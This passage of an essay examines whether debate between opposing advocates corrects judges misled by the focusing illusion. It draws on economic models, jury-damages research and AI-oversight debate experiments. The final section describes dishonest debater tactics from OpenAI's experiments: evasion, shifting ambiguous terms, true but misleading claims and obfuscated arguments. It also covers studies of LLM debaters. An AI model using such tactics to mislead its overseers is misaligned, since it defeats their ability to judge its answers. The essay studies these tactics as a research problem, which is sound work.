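Kőszegi and Szeidl, in *A Model of Focusing in Economic Choice*, also assume that larger differences attract more attention, but they measure them in units of well-being. They multiply each attribute by a weight g(Δ), which increases with the gap Δ between the best and worst options under consideration for that attribute.

They give the example of a laptop that costs either $899 now or $39 a month for 24 months. The monthly payments add up to $936, so paying now is cheaper. But the single payment of $899 attracts more attention than any of the payments of $39, and the buyer chooses to pay monthly if

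g(899) × 899 > g(39) × 936.

Kőszegi and Szeidl call this a bias towards concentration. People are too ready to choose an option with one large advantage over one with many small advantages. The bias disappears when both options' advantages are equally concentrated. A buyer deciding between paying $899 now and $936 in one payment next month chooses correctly, because the larger sum gets the extra attention.

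Perhaps surprisingly, this model predicts the correct verdict for the two towns. The coast's three-point lead on climate is worth 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 in well-being, and the inland town's half-point leads on jobs and ties are worth 0.15 each. Attention in this model depends on the differences in well-being, so the large difference in climate gets no more attention than either of the other two, and the inland town wins.

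The coast's debater does better if the inland town's advantages are split into smaller ones. Suppose they still total 0.30 but consist of six things worth 0.05 each, such as shorter waits for a doctor, a quicker commute and a better library. Suppose also that g(Δ) = Δ. Climate then counts for 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, and the six small advantages together count for 6 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.015. The coast wins, although the inland town is still better by the same amount as before.

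If attention follows the gap in the scores instead, climate gets six times as much attention as jobs or ties in the original example, and the coast wins easily. The evidence doesn't settle which version is right. Kőszegi and Szeidl know of no direct evidence on the exact form of their assumption, though they cite a study by Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert of students randomly assigned to dormitories. First-year students' predictions of how happy they would be depended heavily on features that varied a lot between dormitories, such as location, and not on features that varied little, such as social life. Older students' actual happiness did not show this pattern. Either version of the model could explain these results.

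In this model the gap depends on every option the judge is considering, so a debater could widen it, without saying anything false, by bringing up a third town that nobody would choose. Suppose its winters are three points worse than the inland town's, while its jobs and social ties fall between those of the two real candidates. This doubles the gap on climate. With g(Δ) equal to Δ, the coast and the inland town are now tied, and a third town with even worse winters would make the coast win.

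Two experiments lend some support to this idea. In *Differences Attract*, Andersson, Ingebretsen Carlson and Wengström (2016) added options that people did not choose but that changed the largest difference on an attribute, and found that people's choices became more inconsistent. Bordalo and colleagues describe an older experiment by Kelman, Rottenstreich and Tversky, who asked Stanford students to advise a woman in a dispute with a university over tenure. Half of the students recommended an offer of $45,000 and a public admission of wrongdoing over an affirmative action plan. When the researchers added a third offer, an admission and $35,000 payable to charity, 76 percent recommended the $45,000 offer.

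However, the models differ on which third town to mention. In salience theory, a very cold town lowers the average, so the inland town's climate might look ordinary.

The bias towards concentration matters more when a policy affects many people, because each person's well-being can then count as a separate attribute. Kőszegi and Szeidl imagine a taxpayer who could evade $80 in tax at a cost of ten cents to each of 1,000 other people. The total harm is $100, but each person's share is too small to attract notice. They expect people to be too hostile to policies that bring small gains to many at a larger cost to each of a few. In a debate on such a policy, the side that can describe one ruined shopkeeper has an advantage over the side that can offer thousands of people a slightly shorter journey. Some people think fairness requires giving large losses extra weight. If so, the correct weights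 should already include that extra weight, and the bias would add to it.

### Judging side by side

A debate between two answers has the judge compare them side by side, which is called joint evaluation. The families will live in only one town and will mostly judge it on its own, which is separate evaluation. Hsee and Zhang (2004) argue in *Distinction Bias* that this difference alone can make people choose badly for others, even when they mean well and share the others' tastes.

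In one experiment, students imagined that they had written a book of poems and were selling it on campus. Some compared four outcomes and predicted how happy they would be with each, on a scale from 1 to 9. Others saw only one outcome.

| Copies sold | Predicted happiness, all four in view | Predicted happiness, one in view |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
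| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who could compare the outcomes saw a large difference between selling 80 copies and selling 240, while those who saw only one outcome were pleased to have sold any. Hsee and Zhang conclude that joint evaluation exaggerates differences of degree but not differences in kind, such as the difference between selling some books and none. The flatness in the right-hand column may come partly from how people use rating scales, since someone who sees only "80 copies" has no reason to reserve the higher ratings for a better outcome.

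Hsee and Zhang's chocolate experiment avoids some of this difficulty because people experienced the options. Students in China wrote about either a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate or a success while eating a 5-gram one. Another group chose between these options for other students. They were told to aim for the others' greatest happiness and that the others would never know about the alternative, and 65 percent picked the failure with the larger chocolate. But students who were given only one option were much happier with the success and the small chocolate, at 2.41 on a scale from −4 to 4, compared with −0.71 for the failure and the large one. The size of the chocolate made no detectable difference to how much they enjoyed it.

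A debate judge is in a similar position, comparing two lives on behalf of people who will live only one of them. Hsee and Zhang mention policymakers choosing for their constituents.

The effect can favour either the coast or the inland town. It helps whichever debater's case consists of differences of degree, because the judge will exaggerate those and give differences in kind about the right weight. If both towns have tolerable winters but parents can find work only inland, the judge will exaggerate the difference in climate but not the difference in jobs. If instead only the inland winter is miserable, and both towns offer work but wages are slightly higher inland, the judge will exaggerate the difference in wages. The inland debater could then win by comparing salaries, even if the families would have been happier on the coast.

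A debater's choice of contrast is also less likely to mislead judges about attributes they know well. When Hsee and Zhang replaced book sales with grades from a professor, the students' answers were almost the same in both kinds of evaluation, presumably because every student knows how good a B is. Similarly, a judge with long experience of resettlement might know how much an extra month of snow matters.

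The evidence for distinction bias has held up only in part. *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, by Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, repeated two of the experiments. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in a database of replications, records the outcome as mixed, although the book sales pattern did appear again.

### A judge who sees only a few facts

Even a judge with no psychological bias could favour the coast because a debate is short. Kovařík and Carey analyse this possibility using "feature debates", in which the world is a long list of features and the question depends on some of them. The two debaters know the whole list and take turns revealing the value of one feature each per round, so the judge sees 2N features after N rounds. The judge then makes the best estimate those features allow, and each debater does better the closer their answer is to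 that estimate.

The debaters in this model never lie. Kovařík and Carey assume that the judge can check one feature, so an opponent could expose any lie and lying wouldn't help. The debaters' only strategic choice is which truths to tell. The judge updates correctly on what they reveal but draws no conclusions from what they leave out.

If the honest debater has N turns and the question depends on at most N features, the judge reaches the right answer, because the honest debater can reveal all of them alone. With one more relevant feature, the judge's error can be as large as the scale allows. Suppose the question is whether the inland town has everything the families need, and the judge assumes it does not until someone has shown that every item is there. If there are N + 1 items, the honest debater cannot show them all, and the opponent can win by talking about something else.

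The results are milder when each fact is an independent piece of evidence and the strengths add up. Each debater then reveals their strongest facts first, and the judge's error is the difference between the total strengths of the facts each side left unsaid. We can apply this version to the two towns by treating advantages in well-being as evidence. With one turn each, the debaters mention climate and jobs, and the judge sees a tie at 0.15 each. With two turns, the inland debater adds social ties, the coast's debater has nothing left to add, and the inland town correctly wins. If the inland advantages are instead split into six pieces of 0.05 each, the inland debater needs four turns to get ahead.

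A time limit alone favours concentrated advantages, much as the focusing model does. A debater can strengthen this bias by raising points that sound alarming and take a turn to answer. The debater arguing for the coast might reveal that the inland clinic is closing, and the opponent would have to use a turn to explain that a larger one is opening next door.

More time solves this problem but does not correct a focusing illusion. A judge who gives climate 2.5 times its proper weight will still choose the coast after hearing every relevant fact about both towns. Kovařík and Carey leave biased judges to future work, suggesting as an example a judge who starts with wrong beliefs about the world. They warn that worst-case failures for their ideal judge might become normal with a biased one.

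### Can the opponent win the attention back?

Schkade and Kahneman wrote that politicians can exploit the illusion by "announcing small initiatives with great fanfare", so that people expect the initiatives to change their lives. In the formula, the initiative has a small d, and the fanfare gives it a large a. The economist Bryan Caplan quoted Schkade and Kahneman's passage in the 2010 Bet On It blog post *Focusing Illusion, Climate Change, and Demagoguery*.

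A demagogue may have the audience to himself, but a debater faces an opponent who gains by pointing out how small the initiative is. This is the main objection to the whole idea that debaters could exploit the illusion, and it is a good one. In the two-town example each of the three aspects contributes 0.15, so the coast wins only if

a(climate) > a(jobs) + a(ties).

Suppose the coast's debater has raised attention to climate to 2.5. The inland debater can win without lowering it. Describing a parent who has been out of work for a year might raise attention to jobs to 1.6. With attention to social ties still at 1, the inland town would then win by 2.6 to 2.5. *Focusing Illusion* (Kahneman, 2011) states the illusion as a rule about everything in life, so it must apply to unemployment as much as to sunshine.

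The opponent's task is harder if the judge has limited attention. Suppose the three a's must add up to 3. The coast wins whenever climate takes more than half of the total, so the inland debater has to draw attention away from climate. Even a moving speech about jobs doesn't help if it only draws attention away from social ties.

Disputing the coast debater's claims about the weather may even backfire. Suppose attention to climate is 1.8, and the inland town is ahead by 0.30 to 0.27. The inland debater points out, truthfully, that the coast has storms and damp houses, and the judge cuts the coast's lead on climate from 3 points to 2.5. If attention stayed the same, the coast's total would fall to 0.225. But if spending several minutes thinking about the weather raises the judge's attention to 2.5, the coast's total is 2.5 × 0.05 × 2.5, or about 0.31, and the coast wins. The rebuttal raises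 the coast's total whenever attention grows by a larger factor than the difference in climate shrinks.

The inland debater could instead say that people who live with a climate soon stop thinking about it. This directly addresses how much weight climate should get, and it is probably the best reply. But it still requires talking about the climate, and the judge has to work out from a general fact about human psychology how much less weight to give climate in this particular choice.

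Small advantages are even harder to defend. If the inland town has six, each worth 0.05, a judge who remembers only three will rate the towns equal, even when climate gets its proper weight. If climate gets double weight, the inland debater must make the judge remember all six just to tie, assuming each gets a normal amount of attention. Getting more attention for them is difficult because a small advantage, such as a commute that is four minutes shorter, is hard to picture.

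The inland debater could respond by combining the small advantages into one, which always makes an option more attractive in Kőszegi and Szeidl's model. They imagine a friend who tells the laptop buyer to think of the monthly payments as $936. Similarly, the debater could say that an ordinary Tuesday would be better inland from morning to night. Kovařík and Carey think that such general claims, which an opponent can challenge, are critical to making debate work. But if the coast's debater asks what exactly would be better about Tuesday, an honest answer would list six small things. Kőszegi and Szeidl also doubt that such framing has its full effect, since they expect monthly payments described as a total to feel less expensive than a real single payment.

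*Competitive Framing* (Spiegler, 2014) examines what happens when rivals offer people different ways of looking at the same choice, using two firms whose marketing messages influence how a consumer sees their products. Spiegler says it is not clear in advance whether competition will reduce the manipulation or make it worse. Kőszegi and Szeidl describe one version in which consumers who meet two conflicting frames see through both and judge the products objectively. If judges reacted that way, debate would be an excellent remedy for the focusing illusion. But judges might instead adopt the frame of whoever spoke last. Kovařík and Carey suggest checking for that sort of failure by reversing the order of the speakers and seeing whether the result changes much. This check would miss a judge who finds snow more vivid than a job vacancy whichever debater goes first.

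## What courtroom advocacy shows

The closest existing case to the debate about the two towns is a trial over a serious injury. Opposing lawyers are paid to argue before a judge or jury about how much worse someone's life has become. They are not allowed to present evidence they know to be false, so much of their skill lies in choosing what to show. If the injured person (the plaintiff) wins, the court awards economic damages for losses such as wages and medical bills, and noneconomic damages for pain, suffering and lost enjoyment of life. To set noneconomic damages, jurors have to judge how much the injury has reduced the plaintiff's welfare and then convert that judgment into money. The choice between towns doesn't require this conversion, which introduces errors of its own.

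### Losses that people stop noticing

Sunstein (2008) argued in *Illusory Losses* that trials make the focusing illusion worse. People adapt to many losses, and he suggested that this may be mainly because they stop paying attention to them. A man who lost two fingers years ago doesn't think about his hand most of the time. The jurors in his case have to think about it, because witnesses and lawyers discuss it for days before the judge asks them what the loss is worth.

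On this account, juries award too much for losses that plaintiffs will mostly stop noticing. They may award too little for chronic pain, anxiety and depression, which people can't help noticing. A bad back is harder to show in a courtroom than a missing hand, but it may bother the plaintiff for far more of the day.

The timing of trials could widen the gap between what jurors imagine and what plaintiffs feel. *Hedonic Adaptation and the Settlement of Civil Lawsuits* (Buccafusco, Bronsteen and Masur, 2008) points out that a federal civil case that goes to trial typically takes about two years from filing to judgment. By then many plaintiffs have largely adapted. The essay predicts that they will accept less money as the months pass, making settlement more likely. Fewer than 2 percent of federal civil suits reach trial. If the prediction is right, those few may include a large share of the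 plaintiffs who have adapted least, and their juries would have better reason to be generous than Sunstein's argument suggests.

Sunstein's remedy was to take these awards away from judges and juries and base them on a schedule of damages drawn up by experts.

### How much of the loss is an illusion?

In *Tort Damages and the New Science of Happiness*, Swedloff and Huang (2010) reply that scholars like Sunstein have too much faith in adaptation, look only at plaintiffs' lives after adaptation, and misunderstand what the law compensates.

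A made-up case helps to show how much the first two objections matter. Suppose an injury lowers a plaintiff's well-being by 4 points at first. Part of this loss is permanent, r points of it, and the rest shrinks by 63 percent each year. Over T years the total loss, in points multiplied by years, is

rT + (4 − r)(1 − e^(−T)).

A juror who imagines the first weeks lasting for 40 years arrives at 4 × 40 = 160. If the permanent part is half a point, that estimate is almost seven times the true total of 23.5. If it is 2 points, the estimate is about twice the true total of 82. So the size of the error depends heavily on how complete adaptation is, and Swedloff and Huang think the evidence is weakest on that question.

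The months before adaptation add only 3.5 to the total of 23.5. But for a plaintiff with five years to live, they make up more than half of the loss. Even someone who recovers completely has suffered a real loss of 4 points' worth of a year.

The objection about what the law pays for is more awkward for using jury awards as evidence of a focusing illusion. *Hedonic Damages, Hedonic Adaptation, and Disability* (Bagenstos and Schlanger, 2007) quotes a South Carolina court's definition of damages for lost enjoyment of life. The definition covers limits on a person's ability to take part in and enjoy ordinary activities, as well as hobbies and talents the person can no longer pursue. In a 1967 case, a federal court upheld such damages for a man with two broken heel bones who could no longer dance, ice-skate or hunt for mushrooms. He would still have lost those activities even if he had found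 other pastimes and become as cheerful as before.

Sunstein accepts this point. People can lose capabilities, meaning things they are able to do, without becoming less happy, and Sunstein thinks the law should compensate them for the loss. Capability is another possible measure of well-being, W, with its own right weights. A jury that awards millions for the loss of both legs may badly misjudge the plaintiff's mood ten years later but be about right on what he can no longer do. Likewise, in the resettlement case, a family that loves swimming may be just as happy inland but will have fewer chances to swim.

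Bagenstos and Schlanger accept the research on adaptation but draw a different lesson from it. They think most of the lasting loss of enjoyment after a disabling injury comes from physical pain and from the opportunities that society closes to disabled people. They would have courts award damages for pain, medical care, assistive technology, personal assistance and the accommodations people need to take part in society, but not for the supposed effect of disability itself on the enjoyment of life. They argue that awards for that supposed effect distract from the social choices that make disability a disadvantage, and make it harder for disabled people to adjust. They don't expect plaintiffs to receive less overall, and think they might receive more.

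One objection is that people can adapt to things they should never have had to put up with. Bagenstos and Schlanger quote Amartya Sen's description of the underdog who bears a burden so well that he overlooks it. They answer that adaptation is a reason to look more closely at what people say about their lives rather than ignore it. This matters for deciding the right weights, because if the resettled families say after ten years that they are content inland, they may have found other things to enjoy or they may have given up hoping for more.

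Swedloff and Huang conclude that research on adaptation isn't ready to guide policy. That is a good argument against using the research to justify abolishing jury awards. It is a weaker argument against the narrower claim that jurors think about an injury more than the plaintiff does, which can be true even when adaptation is slow and incomplete.

### What trial lawyers do with attention

Bagenstos and Schlanger collected advice that plaintiffs' lawyers give one another, and much of it concerns contrast. One treatise describes the case of a badly injured mother. Her husband first tells the jury about the family's dinners, holidays and scrapbooks. Her daughter talks next, for less than 15 minutes, about jigsaw puzzles, shopping and plans to redecorate her room. Medical staff then testify that the mother can no longer do any of these things, or even comb her hair.

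All of this may be true. According to the treatise, nobody cross-examines the daughter. The debater for the inland town can dispute the importance of sunshine without seeming cruel, but a defence lawyer who asks a grieving child whether things are really so bad probably hurts the defence more than her answer could help it.

The same treatise says that when a doctor calls a loss "moderate", the lawyer should have the doctor explain that it is moderate compared with the severe injuries a few people have, and stress how devastating it is compared with having no disability. The injury stays the same, but the jury now compares it with something else, and in the salience model of Bordalo and colleagues that is enough to change how much it stands out.

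Lawyers also try to keep jurors from seeing how plaintiffs have adapted to their injuries. One complains that clients write "good" or "not bad today" in the diaries they keep for the case. The treatise warns that plaintiffs may not be the best witnesses to their own suffering, because they have learned to compensate for their limitations. Another experienced lawyer suggests telling the jury that, on medical advice, the client will stay away from the trial except perhaps to testify. Jurors may then infer that the client is too badly hurt to sit through it, and they see little of how the client copes.

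These manuals are evidence of what lawyers believe works, and Bagenstos and Schlanger chose passages that support their case. They also suspect that juries and courts disregard signs of adjustment even when they see them. Their example is a four-year-old boy who lost three toes on a badly maintained escalator in Texas. The jury awarded $17 million, including $6 million for physical impairment and $1 million for future pain and mental anguish. The trial judge cut these two amounts to $1.8 million and about $308,000, and an appeals court restored the full $1 million. But the appeals court only had to decide whether there was enough evidence for the jury's verdict. The jurors may also have been angry with the elevator company as well as sorry for the boy.

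Judges sometimes assume that an injury reduces enjoyment of life, even without an elaborate presentation. In 1906 Maine's highest court upheld damages for a ten-year-old who had lost his left hand. The court said the loss took a great deal of "usefulness and enjoyment" out of his future, but didn't explain how.

In *Under the surface*, Wenner (2017), a lawyer and jury consultant, calls trial lawyers "attention professionals" and advises them to direct jurors towards the evidence that wins. One example is a surgeon who didn't visit a patient after an operation. Colleagues may have seen the patient instead, but jurors who concentrate on the missing visits may conclude that the surgeon didn't care. Here a true fact leads to a false belief. This is a different fault from the focusing illusion, but a rule against lying wouldn't prevent either one.

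Wenner interviewed Kahneman for the article and asked what happens when jurors deliberate. Kahneman thought that disagreement makes people reason more carefully, because they have to persuade someone else. When jurors already agree, discussion makes them more confident and more extreme. This is a problem if a focusing illusion has affected them all in the same way, which seems likely since they watched the same trial.

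American courts do limit some of these appeals. They generally forbid "golden rule" arguments, which ask jurors to put themselves in the plaintiff's place. The usual reason is that jurors should decide as neutral judges, not as if they had been hurt themselves. Bagenstos and Schlanger quote a sample closing argument, for a man who has lost his sight, that comes close to breaking this rule. It asks jurors to imagine needing a haircut and having to ask their wife to drive them there, wait and take them home.

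The ban may reduce sympathy and self-interest, but it does little to prevent the focusing illusion. The lawyer can still describe the plaintiff's trip to the barber in as much detail as the judge will allow. Like jurors, the students in the California experiment were judging other people's lives when they made their mistake.

Rules about numbers vary more. Campbell, Chao and Robertson (2017), in *Time is Money*, surveyed 51 American jurisdictions and found wide differences in whether lawyers may ask for a specific sum or make a per diem argument, a request for a set amount per day of suffering.

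### From an injury to a number

A large award can result from at least three different errors. Let L be a juror's judgment of how much worse the plaintiff's life has become, and let c be the number of dollars the juror thinks appropriate for each unit of loss. The award is then

c × L.

The focusing illusion raises L. Anchoring, the tendency of estimates to move towards a number that people have just considered, can raise c without changing L. Sympathy for the plaintiff or anger at the defendant may raise either one, and may also make the juror more willing to hold the defendant liable. Someone who sees only the final award can't tell which of these happened.

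An experiment that Wenner describes shows something like the reverse of sympathy influencing judges. Researchers asked judges to set damages for the pain and suffering of a mechanic after a faulty lawnmower injured his arm. Some judges first had to rule on whether to admit evidence of his 14-year-old conviction for swindling elderly people. They awarded less than judges who never learned of the conviction. The conviction had no bearing on how much his arm hurt, so attention to the injury is unlikely to explain the difference.

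There is much more evidence on anchoring. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, combines 29 studies with 8,549 participants. Numbers such as a plaintiff's request or a prosecutor's proposed sentence moved decisions by an average of 0.58 standard deviations compared with no number. The average difference between the effects of high and low numbers was 0.91. Correcting for unpublished studies reduced these estimates to 0.40 and 0.62. Legal professionals seemed slightly less susceptible than lay people, but the difference could easily be due to chance. *Judicial Decision-Making* (Engel, 2022), a survey of experiments on judges, notes that the parties can exploit anchoring by introducing a number that suits them.

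This may not be evidence for the focusing illusion, because a demand for $5 million could raise an award without drawing more attention to the injury. The two effects would overlap under one theory of anchoring, in which people who consider whether a number might be right recall facts that would support it. A large request would then bring back the worst parts of the testimony. Under a rival theory, the number changes only how people use the dollar scale. Bystranowski and colleagues think that the evidence favours neither theory overall, but they cite an experiment by Chapman and Bornstein in which larger requests increased awards without changing how severe people thought the harm was, so that c rose and L did not change in the notation above.

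Hans, Helm and Reyna (2018), in *From Meaning to Money*, studied the step from L to dollars more closely. In their theory, jurors first decide whether the plaintiff deserves any damages, then whether the amount should be low, medium or high, and finally look for a number that fits. They asked 154 people to set damages for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, and varied whether the case materials included a number, how large it was and whether it was meaningful. The meaningful numbers were incomes, which help people judge whether an award is large, and the meaningless ones were the cost of renovating a courtroom.

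A large meaningful number raised awards and a small one lowered them, while large and small meaningless numbers made no significant difference. People's sense that the award should be low, medium or high fully accounted for the link between the suffering they perceived and the amount they chose. Awards varied most among people who thought of their award as "medium". If this theory is right, a lawyer has to make the jury feel that the award should be high by describing the injury, and separately give it a number that defines "high". The experiment varied the number, but a focusing illusion would mostly affect the jury's feeling that the award should be high.

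The result also suggests that a number influences jurors more when they can connect it with the case. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effects from inside and outside the law, likewise found large effects overall but weak or no effects from numbers that people merely happened to see. This resembles the finding that a passing mention of climate did not change students' ratings of its importance.

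McAuliff and Bornstein (2010) came closer to the focusing illusion by changing how a request was described but not its total. Plaintiff Magazine's *The psychology of asking a jury for a damage award* describes the experiment for trial lawyers. The 180 participants, all eligible for jury service in Southern California, read about a driver who had swerved and hit an 18-year-old pedestrian. They knew that the driver was liable and had only to decide on damages for pain and suffering. The plaintiff's lawyer either named no figure or asked for about the same total in one of four ways: $175,000, or $10 an hour, $240 a day or $7,300 a month over two years.

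People awarded more after the hourly and lump-sum requests than after the monthly request or no request. The hourly result is surprising if anchoring draws people towards the stated number, because $10 is much smaller than $7,300. The focusing illusion may explain this. A total of $175,000 at $10 an hour assumes that the plaintiff suffers every hour of every day for two years, including while asleep. A juror who accepts that calculation also accepts that the injury fills the plaintiff's whole life.

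There are other explanations. Ten dollars an hour looks like a wage, so the figure may have been meaningful to people, as in Hans and colleagues' theory. A daily request should also make jurors picture constant suffering, but the awards that followed it didn't clearly differ from the rest. Awards also varied more after the hourly request than after the monthly one. McAuliff and Bornstein found no differences in jurors' answers about the parties, the lawyers or the difficulty of choosing a figure, but those answers don't show how much of the plaintiff's day jurors thought the pain occupied.

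In a larger online experiment, Campbell and colleagues showed 732 people a video of a trial. Large lump-sum requests increased awards, as in earlier research. Per diem requests of similar size did not, but they made plaintiffs more likely to win. Campbell and colleagues suggest that per diem arguments may have given lawyers a way to explain a large request. A focusing illusion about the plaintiff's suffering shouldn't affect people's judgment of whether the defendant was at fault, so the plaintiffs' higher chance of winning points towards persuasion or sympathy.

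Jury instructions can also change how jurors think about an injury. *Framing the Jury* (McCaffery, Kahneman and Spitzer, 1995) compared asking mock jurors how much money would make the victim whole now that the injury has happened with asking how much the victim would have demanded beforehand to agree to it, which the paper calls the selling price. Mock jurors awarded more when they thought about the selling price.

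Asking jurors for a selling price has them imagine the moment before the injury, so it may encourage them to picture *becoming* disabled, when the award is supposed to cover *being* disabled. But people also tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it back, even with mugs and pens, where there is no long life afterwards to misimagine. A high selling price isn't necessarily a mistake, either. Nobody would agree to lose a leg for the sum that would keep them as happy afterwards as before, and a court that wants to deter carelessness might reasonably take that into account.

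None of these courtroom experiments isolates the focusing illusion. To do that, researchers would have to vary how much jurors think about the rest of the plaintiff's life while keeping the injury, the damages request and the plaintiff's character the same. They would also have to ask jurors about the plaintiff's well-being separately from the award.

### When the defence answers

Experiments on defence lawyers' replies mostly concern numbers, but they measure whether an opponent can undo an advocate's influence on a judge. *Anchors Away* (Magnus, 2026), a seminar paper for defence lawyers, cites a 2016 experiment in which Campbell and colleagues showed mock jurors a shortened medical malpractice trial. The plaintiff asked for either $250,000 or $5 million in noneconomic damages. The defence ignored the request, attacked it as outrageous, or offered a competing number (a counter-anchor) by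 saying that if the jury awarded anything, it should be only $50,000.

Jurors did not take the counter-anchor as an admission of fault, though defence lawyers often avoid counter-anchors because they fear this. According to Magnus, the counter-anchor reduced awards by 43 percent compared with ignoring the plaintiff's request and by 76 percent compared with attacking it. If both figures are reductions in the average award, then attacking the request left awards more than twice as high as ignoring it. An attack keeps jurors thinking about the plaintiff's figure and offers them no other, much as a rebuttal about storms and damp houses can keep a judge thinking about the weather.

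The choice of reply made some difference when the plaintiff asked for $250,000, but none of the three replies was effective against a request for $5 million, a limit that the overall percentages hide. The $5 million request made jurors slightly less willing to hold the defendant liable, but on average plaintiffs still gained far more from the larger awards than they lost through defeats.

Other research on counter-anchors is mixed. Magnus mentions one experiment in which they reduced awards and another in which they had no effect. Bystranowski and colleagues compared anchoring effects in studies with and without a counter-anchor. The figures below are in standard deviations.

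| Comparison | No other prominent number | Counter-anchor present |
|---|---|---|
| An anchor or none | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| A high anchor or a low one | 0.84 | 1.18 |

The top row suggests that a counter-anchor helps. The bottom row provides no evidence that it stops the plaintiff from gaining by asking for more. However, only ten of the effects in that row come from studies with a counter-anchor, and the difference could be due to chance.

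Both rows would make sense if jurors took something like a weighted average of their own estimate, the plaintiff's number and the defendant's. A low number from the defence would then lower the award, but each extra million in the plaintiff's request would still raise it. An experiment with 475 German law students is consistent with this. The prosecution's and the defence's recommendations both influenced the students' decisions, and their order made no difference. But Engel cites experiments in which the last assessment people heard had the strongest effect.

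If judges treat competing descriptions of a life the same way, an opponent will reduce a focusing illusion but not remove it, and the more extreme advocate will keep an advantage. Kőszegi and Szeidl raised a more encouraging possibility, that people who encounter two conflicting frames see through both.

Judges can also recognize that an advocate's number is inflated and still be influenced by it. The State Bar of Montana's *Jury Economics* describes a case in which 83 percent of mock jurors thought the plaintiff was asking for too much. They said so repeatedly during deliberations, yet all three mock juries awarded more than $40 million, far above what the defendant had expected.

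Something similar may happen in real jury rooms. In the Arizona Jury Project, researchers filmed the deliberations of 50 civil juries. Diamond, Rose and colleagues (2011) found that the jurors were often openly sceptical of the amounts plaintiffs asked for. Even so, Bystranowski and colleagues count the study as observational support for anchoring in real verdicts. Hans and colleagues cite it as evidence that jurors find it hard to settle on any figure, which would help explain why they fall back on a number they distrust. Researchers can't measure the size of the effect from real cases, though, because plaintiffs with worse injuries also ask for more.

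Older evidence supports having an opponent. Engel describes a 1972 experiment by Thibaut, Walker and colleagues, who deliberately biased people against one party and then had them act as judges. The participants ended up less biased when two sides presented the case than under an inquisitorial procedure, in which the court leads the inquiry. But the researchers had created that bias before the hearing, whereas in a focusing illusion the advocacy itself creates the bias.

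The defence in these damages experiments also never described the plaintiff's ordinary day, with its work, meals, friends and television as well as its difficulties. That reply would address focusing most directly, but no published experiment appears to have tested it on a jury. Plaintiffs' lawyers seem to think it would work, since they try hard to keep clients who are coping well out of the courtroom.

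## Whether an opposing debater corrects a misled judge

Experiments on juries mostly measure how much money an advocate can win. Experiments on debate as an oversight method measure how often judges reach the right answer after hearing an opposing debater, which is closer to the problem of the two towns. Nearly all of these debate experiments use questions whose answers the experimenters already know.

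### Early debates between people

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates they ran at OpenAI in late 2019, with people standing in for the AI systems. The questions came from a book of physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater argued honestly for the right answer, and the other argued for a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Free-form debates did not reliably work, even with very capable judges who spent about an hour on them. The team gives no accuracy figures for these debates, so the evidence is the players' own account of what went wrong.

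Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new ones to regain control of the discussion. Much like the coastal debater, they also broke the problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer within that framework. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack the dishonest argument than when they made a positive case of their own. This fits the earlier calculation in which a rebuttal about storms and damp houses helps the coast. But the judges of the physics debates may simply not have understood buoyancy well enough to see what was wrong with the framework.

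The team responded by changing the rules. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, list the problems they found up to 2020 and the rule they added for each, including these four:

| Problem | New rule |
|---|---|
| Evasive answers | Debaters state separate claims and objections, and the next round deals with only one of the disputes |
| Ambiguous wording | A debater can question an earlier copy of the opponent, which doesn't know how the debate has gone since |
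| True claims with a misleading implication | Debaters can argue about which answer the claims support when taken together |
| Endless repetition | A debater pays a small part of their score to choose the topic of the next round |

The rule about ambiguity dealt with arguments such as "the iceberg's displacement increases as the air escapes, so the water spills over." The displacement does increase if "the iceberg" means only the ice, but the conclusion follows only if it means the ice and the air together. A dishonest debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked. If the debaters are AI systems, the opponent could ask what "the iceberg" meant to a copy of the debater saved before it knew which meaning would be convenient.

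The rule about misleading implications matters more for the focusing illusion. Once each round dealt with a single claim, an honest debater facing only true claims had nothing to attack. The new rule lets the inland debater accept every figure about the weather but dispute whether they favour the coast. In a physics debate, the honest player can appeal to a physical law to show that the conclusion doesn't follow. But in the debate about the towns, the judge still has to weigh climate against jobs, and the focusing illusion distorts that comparison.

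Barnes and colleagues also told judges to assume that one debater was perfectly honest, and to rule against any debater they caught lying or misleading. They thought this would be much easier than weighing the overall strength of both cases. A judge choosing between towns still has to weigh both cases, because both debaters' figures are correct and each town is better in some respects.

None of the rules solved the problem of obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano give a simplified example about a very large number that has prime factors nobody can find. The dishonest debater argues that it has none because there are none below some value X and none above it. One of these statements must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding a factor. The argument from the weather has no hidden error, so a method for finding hidden errors would not help the inland debater.

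### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

Later researchers wanted questions that were hard for the judge but had checkable answers, so many used long stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a text wrote one convincing argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Reading both arguments did not help other people choose correctly. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments, but people still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

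Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a better result with longer debates and experienced debaters. Twelve of the 19 participants were on New York University's debate team. The debaters argued about science-fiction stories averaging some 28,000 characters, and the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted, which the judge could trust were genuine. After each round the judge either gave a verdict or accepted a small penalty to hear more. Judges were right in 84 percent of 154 debates, compared with 74 percent of 96 consultancies, in which one person argued for a single answer that was right half of the time. The debates were also shorter than the consultancies, averaging 2.7 rounds instead of 4.

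*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reports a similar benefit with AI debaters. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent with no help. The table compares the two studies, with accuracy in percent.

| Study | Debaters | Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
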